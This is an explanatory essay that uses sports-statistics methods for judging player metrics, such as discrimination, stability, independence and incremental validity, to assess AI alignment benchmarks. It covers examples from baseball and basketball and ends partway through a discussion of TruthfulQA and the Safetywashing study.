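# Judging alignment benchmarks by the standards of sports statistics

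## How sports analysts judge a statistic, and how the test carries over to AI

A player metric is a number meant to summarise how good an athlete is, either at one part of a sport or overall. Some are simple, such as free throw percentage in basketball, which is shots made divided by shots taken. Others come from statistical models with many inputs, such as wins above replacement (WAR), which estimates how many more games a baseball team wins with a given player than it would with an easily found substitute. Clubs use these metrics to decide which players to sign, and award voters and gamblers use them too. Alignment benchmarks have a similar role in artificial intelligence. Each is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with a scoring rule, meant to measure how safely or honestly an AI model behaves. The scores can affect which models companies release and buy, and which ones regulators examine.

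Sports analysts began to grade the metrics themselves once there were too many to choose from. Baseball alone had at least three competing ways to calculate wins above replacement (WAR). Small differences in a metric were also hard to interpret. In September 2015 Josh Donaldson had 7.1 WAR and Mike Trout had 6.8. Arthur (2015), in *Stats can’t tell us whether Donaldson or Trout should win AL MVP*, argued that this gap could not settle who deserved the American League's most valuable player award, because nobody knew which player truly had more WAR. A year later Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, developed a general method for addressing such doubts, inspired partly by Arthur's piece. They tried it on 70 basketball metrics and 40 hockey metrics. Others have since applied it to more sports, including soccer in ElHabr's (2023) *Meta-Analytics for Soccer*.

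### Skill, context and chance

Franks and colleagues start from the idea that every value of a metric reflects a mix of the player's skill, the context in which they played, and chance. Assist totals depend a good deal on context, because a teammate has to make the shot. Chance has a large effect even on simple percentages. A free throw shooter whose true rate is 76% will make 80 or more out of 100 in roughly one season in five.

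In slightly simplified notation, their model for the value of one metric, for player p in season s, is

X_ps = μ + a_s + b_p + c_ps + e_ps

The term μ is the average over all players and seasons. The term a_s is the season's effect on every player, which might come from a rule change, and b_p is the player's effect in every season. The term c_ps covers whatever is specific to that player in that season, such as new teammates, an injury or a better jump shot, and e_ps is chance. The four terms after μ have variances σ²_S, σ²_P, σ²_PS and τ². The difference between c_ps and e_ps is that e_ps would average out to zero in an infinitely long season, while c_ps would remain.

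The model does not fully separate skill from context. If a player spends a whole career under one good coach, b_p includes the coach's effect, and no amount of data on that player alone can separate the two.

### Discrimination, stability and independence

Discrimination is the share of the differences between players in a metric that is real and not chance. For a single season,

D = 1 − (average chance variance of a player's value) / (variance of the observed values across players)

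Under the model this becomes

D = (σ²_P + σ²_PS) / (σ²_P + σ²_PS + τ²)

A value of 0 means that luck accounts for all the differences between players, and 1 means that it accounts for none. The variance across players can be calculated directly from the data, but the chance variance has to be estimated because each season happens only once. Franks and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw games at random from the season, allowing repeats, until they have a full season's worth, then recompute every player's metric. They do this many times and use the spread of each player's recomputed values to estimate how much that player's metric varies by chance.

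Stability is how far a metric keeps its value for the same player over time, once chance is removed:

S = 1 − (average variance of a player's value across seasons, less chance) / (variance across all players and seasons, less chance)

or, under the model,

S = σ²_P / (σ²_P + σ²_S + σ²_PS)

Stability leaves out the chance term τ², so a metric can have low discrimination and high stability. Suppose σ²_P is 4, σ²_S and σ²_PS are 0.5 each, and τ² is 5. Discrimination is then 4.5/9.5, or 0.47, and stability is 4/5, or 0.80. The metric tracks something that hardly changes from year to year, but one season is too short to show it clearly, so more data would help. More games would not help a metric with high discrimination and low stability, because what it measures does change from year to year.

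Independence is the share of a metric's variation that other metrics do not already explain. Franks and colleagues first put every metric on a common bell-curve scale, so that percentages and counts can sit side by side. Then

I = 1 − R² = 1 − r′C⁻¹r

where R² is the share of the metric's variance that a regression on the other metrics explains, r lists its correlations with those metrics, and C is the table of their correlations with one another. With a single other metric and a correlation of 0.9, independence is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. The direction of the correlation makes no difference: a metric that falls whenever another rises is as redundant as one that rises with it. The score also depends on which other metrics are in the comparison. Adding one can lower independence but never raise it, so a figure for independence means little without the list behind it.

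All of these figures also depend on the group of players. Basketball centres differ less from one another in rebounds than players across the league do, so rebounds discriminate less well among centres. A club that wants a new centre should calculate the figures using only centres.

### Relevance and what a metric adds

None of the three formulas includes winning. Franks and colleagues give the example of a player's birthplace zip code, which separates players perfectly, never changes, and is unrelated to any other statistic, but is useless for deciding whom to sign. They therefore suggest a fourth criterion, relevance, which is how much a metric bears on the outcome people care about. They give no formula for relevance, which might be a qualitative judgement about what the metric means or a measured causal or predictive link to an outcome such as wins or revenue.

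A relevant metric can still be superfluous. If a new rating predicts wins only because good players get more minutes, a club could have looked at minutes. Psychologists call the missing property incremental validity, which Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, define as whether a measure adds to the prediction of an outcome beyond what other data already predict. The idea goes back to Sechrest in 1963, who set the bar by cost. A psychological test should beat a short case history, simple biographical facts and a brief interview, and preferably any simpler and cheaper test too. In regression terms the quantity of interest is

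ΔR² = R²(baseline plus new metric) − R²(baseline alone)

One study in the review shows the procedure. Watkins and Glutting tested whether the pattern of a child's scores across the parts of an intelligence test helps to predict school achievement. They entered the child's average score into the prediction first, then the scatter of the part-scores, then the shape of the profile. Scatter added nothing significant to the average, but shape did add something.

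Independence does not measure whether a statistic helps predict an outcome. Zip code, for example, has an independence of 1, yet nobody would expect it to improve a forecast of wins.

Incremental validity can mislead. Hunsley and Meyer note that when an outcome is very rare, even a good test can add only a little to the prediction, which is a problem for predicting rare and serious failures. A noisy baseline also makes false increments easy to find. If two tests measure the same ability with error, adding the second improves the prediction by averaging out some of that error, even though it measures nothing new.

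### Crediting the past and choosing for the future

Whether a source of variation is noise depends on the decision. Franks and colleagues distinguish attribution, which means crediting a player with a share of past results, from acquisition, which means deciding whether to sign or keep the player. Someone voting on a season's award can credit a player for shots that went in partly through luck or teammates' help, and need not care whether the player can repeat the season. A club offering a five-year contract has to remove the effects of luck and teammates from its estimate of the player, because the luck will not carry over and the teammates may not either.

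Franks and colleagues qualify their point about luck in attribution with "arguably", and Arthur's example suggests why. Voters can ignore luck if they reward results as they happened, but not if they treat WAR as an estimate of how much a player was really worth. In that case, a gap of 0.3 WAR may not reflect a real difference between players.

Both kinds of decision arise in AI. An investigator who wants to know which model gave dangerous advice last month is making an attribution decision, so a dangerous response counts in full even if it was unlucky. A hospital choosing a model for its staff is making an acquisition decision. It needs to know how the model will behave on future prompts, and a score that depends heavily on one lucky run or one lenient scoring rule predicts that poorly.

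### From players to models

Most of the AI models discussed here are language models, programs that produce text in response to a prompt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, so the same prompts with a different scoring rule make a different benchmark. Each prompt, question or scenario is an item. The scorer turns a response into a score, and can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, or another language model with instructions for judging. The panel is the set of models on which someone compares a benchmark.

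An item in a refusal benchmark might ask for help with a crime, and the model passes by declining. Items in an over-refusal benchmark look harmful but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, and the model passes by answering.

Whatever a benchmark tests, its results go in the same kind of table, which *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls the response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. An analyst can treat the table much like a season of box scores.

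| In sport | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Player | A model, or one developer's line of models |
| Game | An item, or one of several sampled responses to the same item |
| Season | A new release, or a later retest of the same model |
| Teammates, coach, opponents | Prompt wording, tools, the scorer |
| League | The panel |
| Wins | Safe conduct in use |

Most of the formulas carry over with little change. Truong and Koyejo define a benchmark's reliability as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. This is the same quantity as discrimination, but "reliability" is the older term and comes from educational testing. They also use it to calculate a margin of error. If scores across a panel have a standard deviation of 5 points and reliability is 0.90, the standard error of one model's score is 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points. A 95% interval then extends about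 3.2 points either way, so two models 2 points apart could easily swap places on a rerun.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) built a measure similar to discrimination for people who train models. It is the ratio of a benchmark's signal to its noise. Signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much a single model's score varies between checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training, also relative to the average. On one science benchmark, a small model's accuracy moved over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. Developers often train small models on rival datasets and use the winner's data for a large model, so Heineman and colleagues counted how often the small models' ranking matched that of larger ones, across 25 datasets. The ratio tracked this agreement across benchmarks,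 with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the result may not carry over to safety tests, but it is a reason to think that a measure like discrimination has practical value.

Like the zip code, an AI benchmark can be reliable without being valid. Truong and Koyejo imagine a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would have very high internal consistency but almost no validity. They also warn that a very reliable benchmark may be measuring how many of its items leaked into the training data.

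### Where the comparison is loose

Stability over time is the hardest part of the test to apply to AI. Players age, practise and get hurt between seasons, but a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which don't change once the developer fixes them. Retesting the same model a year later therefore measures only run-to-run variance, the spread in scores when the same model repeats the same test, plus the effect of any changes to the prompts, software or scorer. The exception is a model that the developer hosts and may alter without notice. Truong and Koyejo list these silent updates as a source of noise. Stability in the sporting sense applies only from one release to the next, and each release is a different set of weights under a similar name.

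Fixed weights also let an evaluator measure directly how much a model's results vary by chance, by giving it the same item a hundred times. Sports analysts can't do this because they can't replay a season.

Panels of AI models are small, and many of the models are related. Franks and colleagues had data on every NBA player from 2000 onwards, while Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. That work took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. The 53 models came from only 31 families, and models in the same family tend to score alike, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole families when they computed their margins of error. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), one base model can appear several times because each reasoning setting counts as a separate configuration. The study started with 548 configurations, of which 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

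Correlations estimated from small samples are imprecise. With 20 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 400 players, the range would be about 0.42 to 0.57. Tests of independence and incremental validity both rely on correlations, so a panel of AI models will often be too small to support a conclusion more precise than "some overlap" or "perhaps a little extra". Larger panels exist, including one public leaderboard that covered more than 4,500 models, though on only six benchmarks.

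Developers can also train towards a test. Athletes chase statistics too, but a basketball player who wants more points has to score, which helps the team. A developer can raise a model's refusal score by training it on prompts like the benchmark's, without necessarily improving anything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to look for this in tests of ability. The method separates benchmarks on which a leading developer has publicly reported a result from the rest, estimates each model's ability from each group, and compares the two estimates. A model that looks much stronger on the publicised benchmarks may have been trained towards them. The sorting is crude, since reporting a score doesn't mean the developer trained for it, but the method could in principle be used on safety benchmarks too.

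Safety benchmarks also differ from sports statistics in how they are scored. In basketball, anyone can see whether a free throw went in, but in a safety test another language model often decides whether a response was harmful. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they share a subject or because they share a scoring format. When they divided benchmarks into those scored by a judging model and all others, shared format strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.53), while shared subject did not (−0.06). When they used three formats instead, subject did count, at about half the weight of format. Nobody assigned scoring methods to benchmarks at random, so part of the effect may come from differences in content that the subject labels miss. Even so, the scoring method appears to influence how models rank.

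The bottom row of the table is the weakest because no one keeps a complete count of how safely models behave in use, whereas a league publishes its wins and losses. Zhu faces the same problem with economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, and adapts incremental validity so that it doesn't require an outside outcome. Zhu hides one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven, first using a single index of general ability and then using several underlying factors. Under the linear methods that fitted best, using several factors cut the squared error on the hidden economic benchmarks by 0.037, on a scale where the variance of the scores is about 1. Under tree-based methods, the single index predicted better. This is a fair test of whether a set of benchmarks contains more information than a single number can capture, but it cannot show that any of them predicts how models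 behave outside the test.

Another difference is that an athlete in a match is normally trying to win, so the statistics reflect ability. Alignment benchmarks are mostly meant to measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and that tendency can shift with the setting in ways that a free throw percentage does not.

### A worked example

Five models take a safety test of 100 items, and their pass rates are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. The mean is 0.94, and the squared distances from it average 0.0008, which is the observed variance across models. For chance, the variance of a pass rate p over n items is p(1 − p)/n. The values of p(1 − p) for the five models are 0.0900, 0.0736, 0.0564, 0.0384 and 0.0196, with an average of 0.0556. Dividing by 100 gives 0.000556. So

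D = 1 − 0.000556/0.0008 = 0.305

or about 0.31. More than two thirds of the spread between these models is what luck alone would be expected to produce. Had the same five pass rates come from a test of 400 items, the chance variance would be 0.000139 and discrimination about 0.83. A reader who sees only the five scores has no way to tell which of these situations applies. That makes it unfortunate that so few benchmarks come with the missing information: Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

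Adding 300 items to the shorter test would not necessarily raise its discrimination from 0.31 to 0.83, because some of the observed spread was luck and the five scores would probably draw closer together with more items. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Truong and Koyejo give for this purpose, predicts that a test K times as long will have a discrimination of Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the present value. With ρ at 0.305 and K at 4, the predicted discrimination is 0.64. Reaching 0.90 would take about 2,050 items.

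Five models is also a very small sample. The estimator of Franks and colleagues divides the sum of squared distances by the number of players, or here by the five models. The more usual sample variance divides by one less, which would change the two figures to 0.44 and 0.86. With hundreds of players, the choice of divisor would make almost no difference.

The calculation treats each model's items as a separate random draw, but all five models answer the same items. An unusually hard set therefore lowers all their scores together and disturbs the ranking less than the formula assumes, which makes 0.31 somewhat pessimistic. An error that affects all of one model's responses has the opposite effect. A scorer biased against one model's style will mark it down throughout the benchmark, so adding items will not average out the bias.

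Truong and Koyejo handle this by splitting the noise by source. With n_i items and n_r scorers, their version of reliability is

G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pi/n_i + σ²_pr/n_r + σ²_e/(n_i n_r))

where σ²_p is the true variance between models, σ²_pi reflects items that are unusually hard for particular models, σ²_pr reflects scorers that are unusually harsh on particular models, and σ²_e is the remainder. In one of their simulations these are 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. On those figures a test with 100 items and one scorer has a reliability of 0.766. Going to 400 items raises it to 0.768. Keeping the 100 items and averaging over three scorers raises it to 0.91.

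## Three sports statistics put to the test

### Three-point percentage

A basketball player's three-point percentage is the share of their long-range shots that go in. When Franks and colleagues scored basketball's metrics, it came last for both discrimination and stability. Chance accounted for more than half of the differences between players in a single season. They suggest that players' true percentages lie close together, so luck causes much of the spread. Shooters also depend on their team to create open shots, and that changes from year to year. Free throw percentage also separates players poorly within a season, but it stays fairly stable over a player's career because teammates have no effect on the shot.

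As a made-up but plausible example, suppose the league average is 36% and a player takes 300 three-pointers in a season. Chance alone then gives the player's shooting percentage a standard deviation of √(0.36 × 0.64/300), or 2.8 percentage points. A true 36% shooter will finish more than three percentage points above or below 36% in over a quarter of seasons.

The players at the top of such a list are therefore partly good and partly lucky. Next season most of them will keep the skill and lose the luck, so as a group they will fall back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A forecaster can allow for it in advance by mixing the player's observed rate with the average:

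estimate = w × (observed rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of attempts, and k is the number of attempts at which the observed rate and the average get equal weight. For a percentage, k is p(1 − p)/σ², where p is the average rate and σ² is the variance of players' true rates. The value of k rises as the true rates get closer together. When every player has the same number of attempts, w is the metric's discrimination.

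If chance accounts for half of the spread at 300 attempts, k is also 300. A player who made 42% of 300 shots then has an estimated true rate of 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 36, or 39%. The same 42% gets a weight of one quarter and an estimate of 37.5% on 100 attempts, and a weight of three quarters and an estimate of 40.5% on 900.

Franks and colleagues applied a version of this formula to three-point shooting. They pulled each season's percentage towards the player's own career average instead of the league's, and estimated from the data how strong the pull should be. The adjusted figure had better discrimination and stability than the raw one. It is biased, because it understates a season in which a player really improved, but in theory the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. Some of the gain in stability is automatic, because pulling every season towards one career average makes a player's seasons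 look more alike. A career average can also include later seasons, so a club making a decision partway through a career would have to use only the seasons played so far.

### Hits on balls in play

Baseball has a statistic with even less skill in it, at least for pitchers. When a batter hits the ball into the field, the fielders may or may not turn it into an out, and analysts had long struggled to separate the pitcher's part in this from the fielders'. In January 2001 Voros McCracken, then a student in Chicago, proposed an answer in *Pitching and Defense*, an article for Baseball Prospectus. McCracken set aside the events that fielders can hardly affect, which are strikeouts, walks, hit batters and home runs, and looked at what remained:

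hits per ball in play = (hits − home runs) / (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − hit batters)

McCracken concluded that major-league pitchers differ little, if at all, in their ability to keep opponents' batting average on balls in play low.

McCracken based much of his case on comparing one year with the next. Greg Maddux had one of the best rates of hits on balls in play in baseball in 1998, one of the worst in 1999 and one of the better ones in 2000. Pedro Martinez went from one of the worst in 1999 to the best in 2000. McCracken published no coefficients but reported that walks and strikeouts correlated very well from year to year, home runs somewhat well, and hits on balls in play hardly at all. The rate for the rest of a pitcher's team predicted his rate the next season better than his own did, which suggests that what little consistency there was came largely from the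 fielders and the home park.

McCracken also paired pitchers who were alike in everything except hits allowed. A year later, the group that had given up many hits allowed hits at a rate of .292 and the other group at .291, and their earned run averages (ERA, the runs a pitcher allows per nine innings) were identical. In a final check, close to a test of incremental validity, McCracken forecast the next season's ERA from a pitcher's other statistics plus either the pitcher's own rate of hits on balls in play or the team's. The forecast with the team's rate was better.

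According to a later article in Baseball Prospectus, McCracken softened the claim over time, from saying that pitchers had no control to saying that the differences between them were too small to matter. In a Baseball Prospectus reply to readers, McCracken also allowed that pitchers with trick deliveries, such as Tim Wakefield, might be exceptions. The Hardball Times' *What's a batted ball to do?* later judged that the theory had been revised and qualified but had held up reasonably well.

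The softer version is consistent with the missing correlation. McCracken found that most pitchers with long careers had rates between .280 and .290, which would fit a standard deviation of .005 in true rates. A starting pitcher's full season has about 550 balls in play, and over that many, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about .019 in the rate. With these values, k in the formula above is about 8,200 balls in play, or 15 seasons. One season's rate then gets a weight of only 6%, and the expected correlation from one year to the next is about 0.06, so a comparison of two seasons would barely reveal a real difference between pitchers.

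### What a missing correlation proves

In *Underestimating the Fog*, the baseball writer Bill James (2004) argued that analysts had dismissed many supposed skills as luck because the players who did well one year did not do well the next. The most famous case was Dick Cramer's 1977 study of clutch hitting, the supposed ability to bat better when the game is at stake. Cramer found no link between players' clutch performance in 1969 and in 1970, and concluded that clutch hitting was luck. James replied that "random data proves nothing", because a study too weak to detect a skill will also produce random data.

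Under the model that Franks and colleagues use, the correlation between two seasons is roughly

r = σ²_P / (σ²_P + σ²_PS + τ²)

The numerator includes only lasting differences between players, while the denominator also includes chance, τ². A low value can therefore mean that the skill does not last or that one season is too noisy to reveal it. The stability score avoids this ambiguity if τ² is estimated well.

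James thought the danger was greatest for statistics made by subtracting one number from another. The subtraction keeps the luck in both numbers, while much of the skill cancels out. Clutch hitting is measured this way, as a player's average in tense situations minus the average in others. So is the platoon differential, which is how much better a batter hits against pitchers who throw with the opposite hand. In 1988 James concluded from the year-to-year method that individual platoon differentials were luck, but by 2004 James thought this was wrong.

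James said loosely that if two statistics are each 30% luck, their difference may be as much as 60% luck. The share can be even higher. Suppose each statistic has a variance of 1, of which 0.7 is skill and 0.3 is luck, and the two skills have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the difference then includes 2 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.28, from skill and 0.6 from luck, so the difference is 68% luck. The same arithmetic applies to any score that subtracts one test result from another, including a comparison of an AI model's behaviour under two prompts.

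Birnbaum (2008), in *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test*, accepted that a weak study can miss a real skill but called James's general claim "certainly false". An analyst can work out how large a skill a study would have caught. Birnbaum first repeated Cramer's test on 14 pairs of seasons between 1974 and 1990. The first pair covered 137 players and had a correlation of 0.0155. At that rate, a player whose batting average was 110 points (.110) higher in the clutch one year would be expected to hit about two points higher the next. None of the 14 pairs showed a significant positive correlation.

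Birnbaum then gave simulated players a clutch skill of known size and ran the same test on them. The last column below, a further calculation from those results, gives the chance that the test would find nothing in 14 seasons in a row, as it did with the real players, if the skill were that large.

| Standard deviation of true clutch skill | Simulations in which the test found it | Chance of 14 empty seasons |
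|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 11 of 14 | practically none |
| 20 points | 12 of 28 | 0.04% |
| 15 points | 11 of 56 | about 5% |
| 10 points | 5 of 56 | about 27% |

A regression on all 14 pairs, with 2,057 comparisons, also failed to detect clutch skill. Birnbaum concluded that the standard deviation of clutch skill is almost certainly below 15 points and probably below 10. However, 12 of the 14 correlations were positive, which Birnbaum could not explain. If each sign were a coin flip, at least 12 would be positive less than 1% of the time, so a very small skill remains possible.

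James answered in *Mapping the Fog* (2008). According to the blog Dan Agonistes (2005), he ran the Cramer test on an imaginary league in which 20% of hitters were 25 points better in the clutch. If the other 80% had no clutch skill, the standard deviation across that league would be exactly 10 points, which is where Birnbaum's own simulations start to miss the effect. The two therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. James was right that the test could miss a skill that a fifth of players had, but nobody could use a season of clutch statistics to find those players, as Birnbaum argued.

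James largely exempted McCracken's finding because fielders turn about 70% of balls in play into outs in almost every park and era. A pitcher who gets outs on 75% of them has probably been lucky. McCracken's case was also stronger than Cramer's because the matched groups and the ERA forecasts supported it, in addition to the lack of a correlation.

The same check is worth running on small panels of AI models. If the true correlation between the safety scores of a developer's consecutive releases were 0.5, a standard two-sided test on models from 20 developers would detect it only about 60% of the time.

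### Five ratings and one component

A metric can separate players well and hold steady for years but still duplicate information in other metrics. Franks and colleagues tested for this redundancy with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several metrics that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. They applied it to five measures of a basketball player's overall contribution: win shares, value over replacement player, player efficiency rating, box plus-minus and points. One such sum explained about three quarters of the variation in all five. If every pair were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.69.

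Agreement among all five ratings of a player is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent. Two of them, win shares and value over replacement player, also grow with playing time. Franks and colleagues found that this is the main reason they look more reliable than ratings per minute or per possession. Their apparent reliability does not mean that they contain a stronger signal about skill.

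Defensive metrics overlapped less, with the first component explaining only 51% of the variation in a set of five. Steals were among the most distinctive statistics in basketball, since the other 69 metrics together explained only about 60% of their variation. In hockey the equivalent was takeaways, at 27%. But a single near-duplicate can remove a metric's independence. How often a hockey player starts a shift in the defensive zone looks quite distinctive until the comparison includes the matching statistic for the offensive zone, which predicts it almost perfectly.

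### Marcel, the forecast to beat

Tom Tango, a baseball analyst who also writes as TangoTiger, built the Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System as a minimum standard for other forecasting systems. He named it after a monkey because it uses as little intelligence as possible. In The Hardball Times' *Forecasting 2006* (2006), Tango called it "the worst forecasting system that you could possibly accept" and said any system that takes countless hours to build had better beat it.

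TangoTiger (2004), in *The 2004 Marcels*, gives the recipe for hitters:

1. Take the player's last three seasons. Multiply the totals from the latest by 5, the one before by 4 and the earliest by 3, and add them up.
2. Add 1,200 plate appearances (a batter's turns at bat) of league-average performance.
3. Divide to get a rate per plate appearance.
4. Multiply by the expected number of plate appearances, which is half of last season's, plus a tenth of the season before's, plus 200.
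5. Adjust for age, by adding 0.6% for each year under 29 or subtracting 0.3% for each year over.
6. Rescale the results to the league's current average.

As an example, Tango projected home runs for Carlos Beltrán, who had hit 24, 29 and 26 in the previous three seasons. His weighted totals were 318 home runs in 7,938 plate appearances. An average hitter would hit about 34.4 in the 1,200 added appearances. The combined rate is 352.4/9,138, or 0.0386, which gives 22 home runs over an expected 573 plate appearances.

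Step 2 uses the n/(n + k) formula again, with k set to 1,200. Beltrán's own record gets a weight of 7,938/9,138, or 0.87, and the league average gets the rest. Because the season weights average 4, the 1,200 corresponds to about 300 ordinary plate appearances, or half a season. Marcel uses the same k for every hitting statistic, even though luck affects some far more than others, so one obvious improvement would be to set k separately for each.

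Tango admits that any forecast is of little use for predicting how one player will do. Before the 2005 season, Marcel projected 28 to 30 home runs for each of 13 hitters. They averaged 29.5, but their individual totals ranged from 16 to 51.

Several analysts have since compared Marcel with more elaborate systems, including PECOTA, ZiPS, Steamer, CHONE and Oliver. Baseball Prospectus' *Reintroducing PECOTA* covers 2010, FanGraphs' *Testing Projections for 2011* covers 2011, and The Hardball Times' *Evaluating The 2014 Projection Systems* covers 2014. Beyond the Box Score compared projections for hitters in 2015. In the table, OPS and wOBA are summary measures of hitting, and lower errors are better. Errors are comparable only within a row because the analysts calculated them differently.

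| Season and forecast | Marcel's error | Best rival | Weakest rival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 hitters, OPS | .070 | PECOTA and CHONE, .069 | the same | Baseball Prospectus |
| 2011 hitters, wOBA | .0330 | PECOTA, .0317 | Cairo, .0333 | FanGraphs |
| 2011 pitchers, ERA | 0.907 | Steamer, 0.832 | Oliver, 1.042 | FanGraphs |
| 2014 hitters, wOBA | .0289 | ZiPS, .0274 | Oliver, .0280 | The Hardball Times |
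| 2015 hitters, wOBA relative to league | .094 | Steamer, .088 | ZiPS, .106 | Beyond the Box Score |

At least one system beat Marcel every time, but never by much. The 2011 contest also included an even cruder forecast, the previous season's statistics, which had an error of .0388 for hitters and 1.282 for pitchers. Marcel, which relies mainly on three years of data and some regression to the mean, achieved about four fifths of the best system's improvement over that forecast, for both hitters and pitchers.

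The rivals did better mainly where they had information that Marcel lacks. In 2014 Marcel tied with Steamer on hitters with long major-league records but fell well behind on rookies, because it uses no minor-league data and assigns every newcomer the league average. Steamer's lead on pitchers in 2011 came after it added pitch speed as an input, which one of its creators credited for the result. The advantage on rookies did not hold in 2015, when, on a small sample, the league-average guess predicted their overall hitting slightly better than any other system.

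The contests need the same scrutiny as the statistics. ZiPS finished first in 2014 and last in 2015, so one season's winner is a poor guide to the next. Changes to the systems may explain some of that drop, but luck also has a large effect on a single season of baseball.

Comparing systems on total error doesn't show whether one adds anything to the others. FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Hitter Forecasts Part 2* tested this by finding the best weighted mix of six forecasts for each of five statistics and dropping any forecast that contributed nothing new. Marcel stayed in the mix for four of the five. For home runs, the best mix was 53% Marcel and 47% an average of fans' predictions. The forecasts from the broadcaster CBS dropped out of all five mixes. Readers objected that the analysis fitted and tested the weights on the same season, which makes any mix look more accurate than it is. One reader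 had tried the same thing and found that the best weights changed from year to year.

A plain average avoids that problem because it has no weights to fit. In FanGraphs' *Reviewing OOPSY's Debut Season* (2025), the average of four systems beat each of them for both hitters and pitchers, and the individual systems finished close together. Marcel was not in that comparison, but OOPSY, the new system under review, starts from Marcel, as many popular systems do.

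### The indicator and the model behind it

Anyone can check a forecast once the season has been played, but many newer sports statistics have no known result to check against. Davis, Bransen and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology and Evaluation in Sports Analytics*, argue that analysts must therefore evaluate the indicator, meaning the number a club uses to judge players, separately from the statistical model that produces it.

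Their earlier workshop paper, *Evaluating Sports Analytics Models* (2022), uses expected goals in soccer to explain the difference. A model estimates the chance that each shot will go in, based on details such as distance and angle. A player's expected goals are the sum of those chances. Analysts can test the model's estimates against results, because every shot either scores or doesn't. If the model gives a set of shots a 20% chance each, about one in five should go in. But there is no record of how good a player's chances "really" were over a season, so that test can't settle whether the total is a good measure of the player.

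Davis and colleagues say an indicator should offer insight that existing numbers don't, make sense to people who know the sport, and not swing wildly. They are wary of the common practice of validating a new indicator by correlating it with established ones such as goals or market value. An indicator that ranks players exactly as goals do adds nothing, and market value partly reflects a player's commercial appeal. Some analysts instead test whether an indicator predicts the results of future matches, which comes closer to measuring its relevance.

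An alignment benchmark scored by another language model has the same two layers. Evaluators can compare the judging model's verdict on each response with those of human raters, and close agreement would show that the judging model works. The benchmark's total could still be a poor measure of how safely the tested model behaves if the prompts are unlike the ones people send.

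## TruthfulQA and the correlation with capability

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that test whether a language model repeats common human misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions themselves, covering 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. They focused on imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. More training should make a model better at multiplication, but it may also make the model better at imitating people, including their superstitions.

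Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on OpenAI's GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 of the same kind without testing them. This filtering makes a test look especially hard for the model used to build it. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so the phrasing probably did not cause their errors on the originals.

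In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence or so and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to everything therefore gets a perfect score, so TruthfulQA also scores how informative the answers are. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size.

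There is also a multiple-choice form, which needs no human judge. The original paper took the probability that a model assigns to each reference answer and computed

score = (total probability of the true answers) / (total probability of all the answers)

A simpler variant called MC1 pairs one true answer with four or five false ones. The model passes an item if it gives the true answer the highest probability. Researchers have used MC1 widely because it takes few resources to run.

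### The Safetywashing study

By 2024 the relationship with size had reversed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could raise their scores on safety benchmarks simply by building more capable models. They use the word in the title to mean presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. The study is in effect a test of independence against a single metric, a summary of general ability.

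They began with twelve benchmarks of ability, covering subjects such as logic, medicine, mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis, the method that Franks and colleagues applied to five basketball ratings, gave each benchmark a weight w. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results z:

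capability score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

The last step was to rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. With m models and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ren and colleagues call this the capabilities correlation. They reversed some scores first so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

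The panel consisted of 26 chat models with downloadable weights from eight developers, including eight sizes of Qwen1.5. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve ability benchmarks. A separate analysis covered 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

The table gives some of the results for chat models. The last column is a further calculation, 1 − ρ², which approximates the independence score when general ability is the only comparison.

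| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 0.21 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 0.32 |
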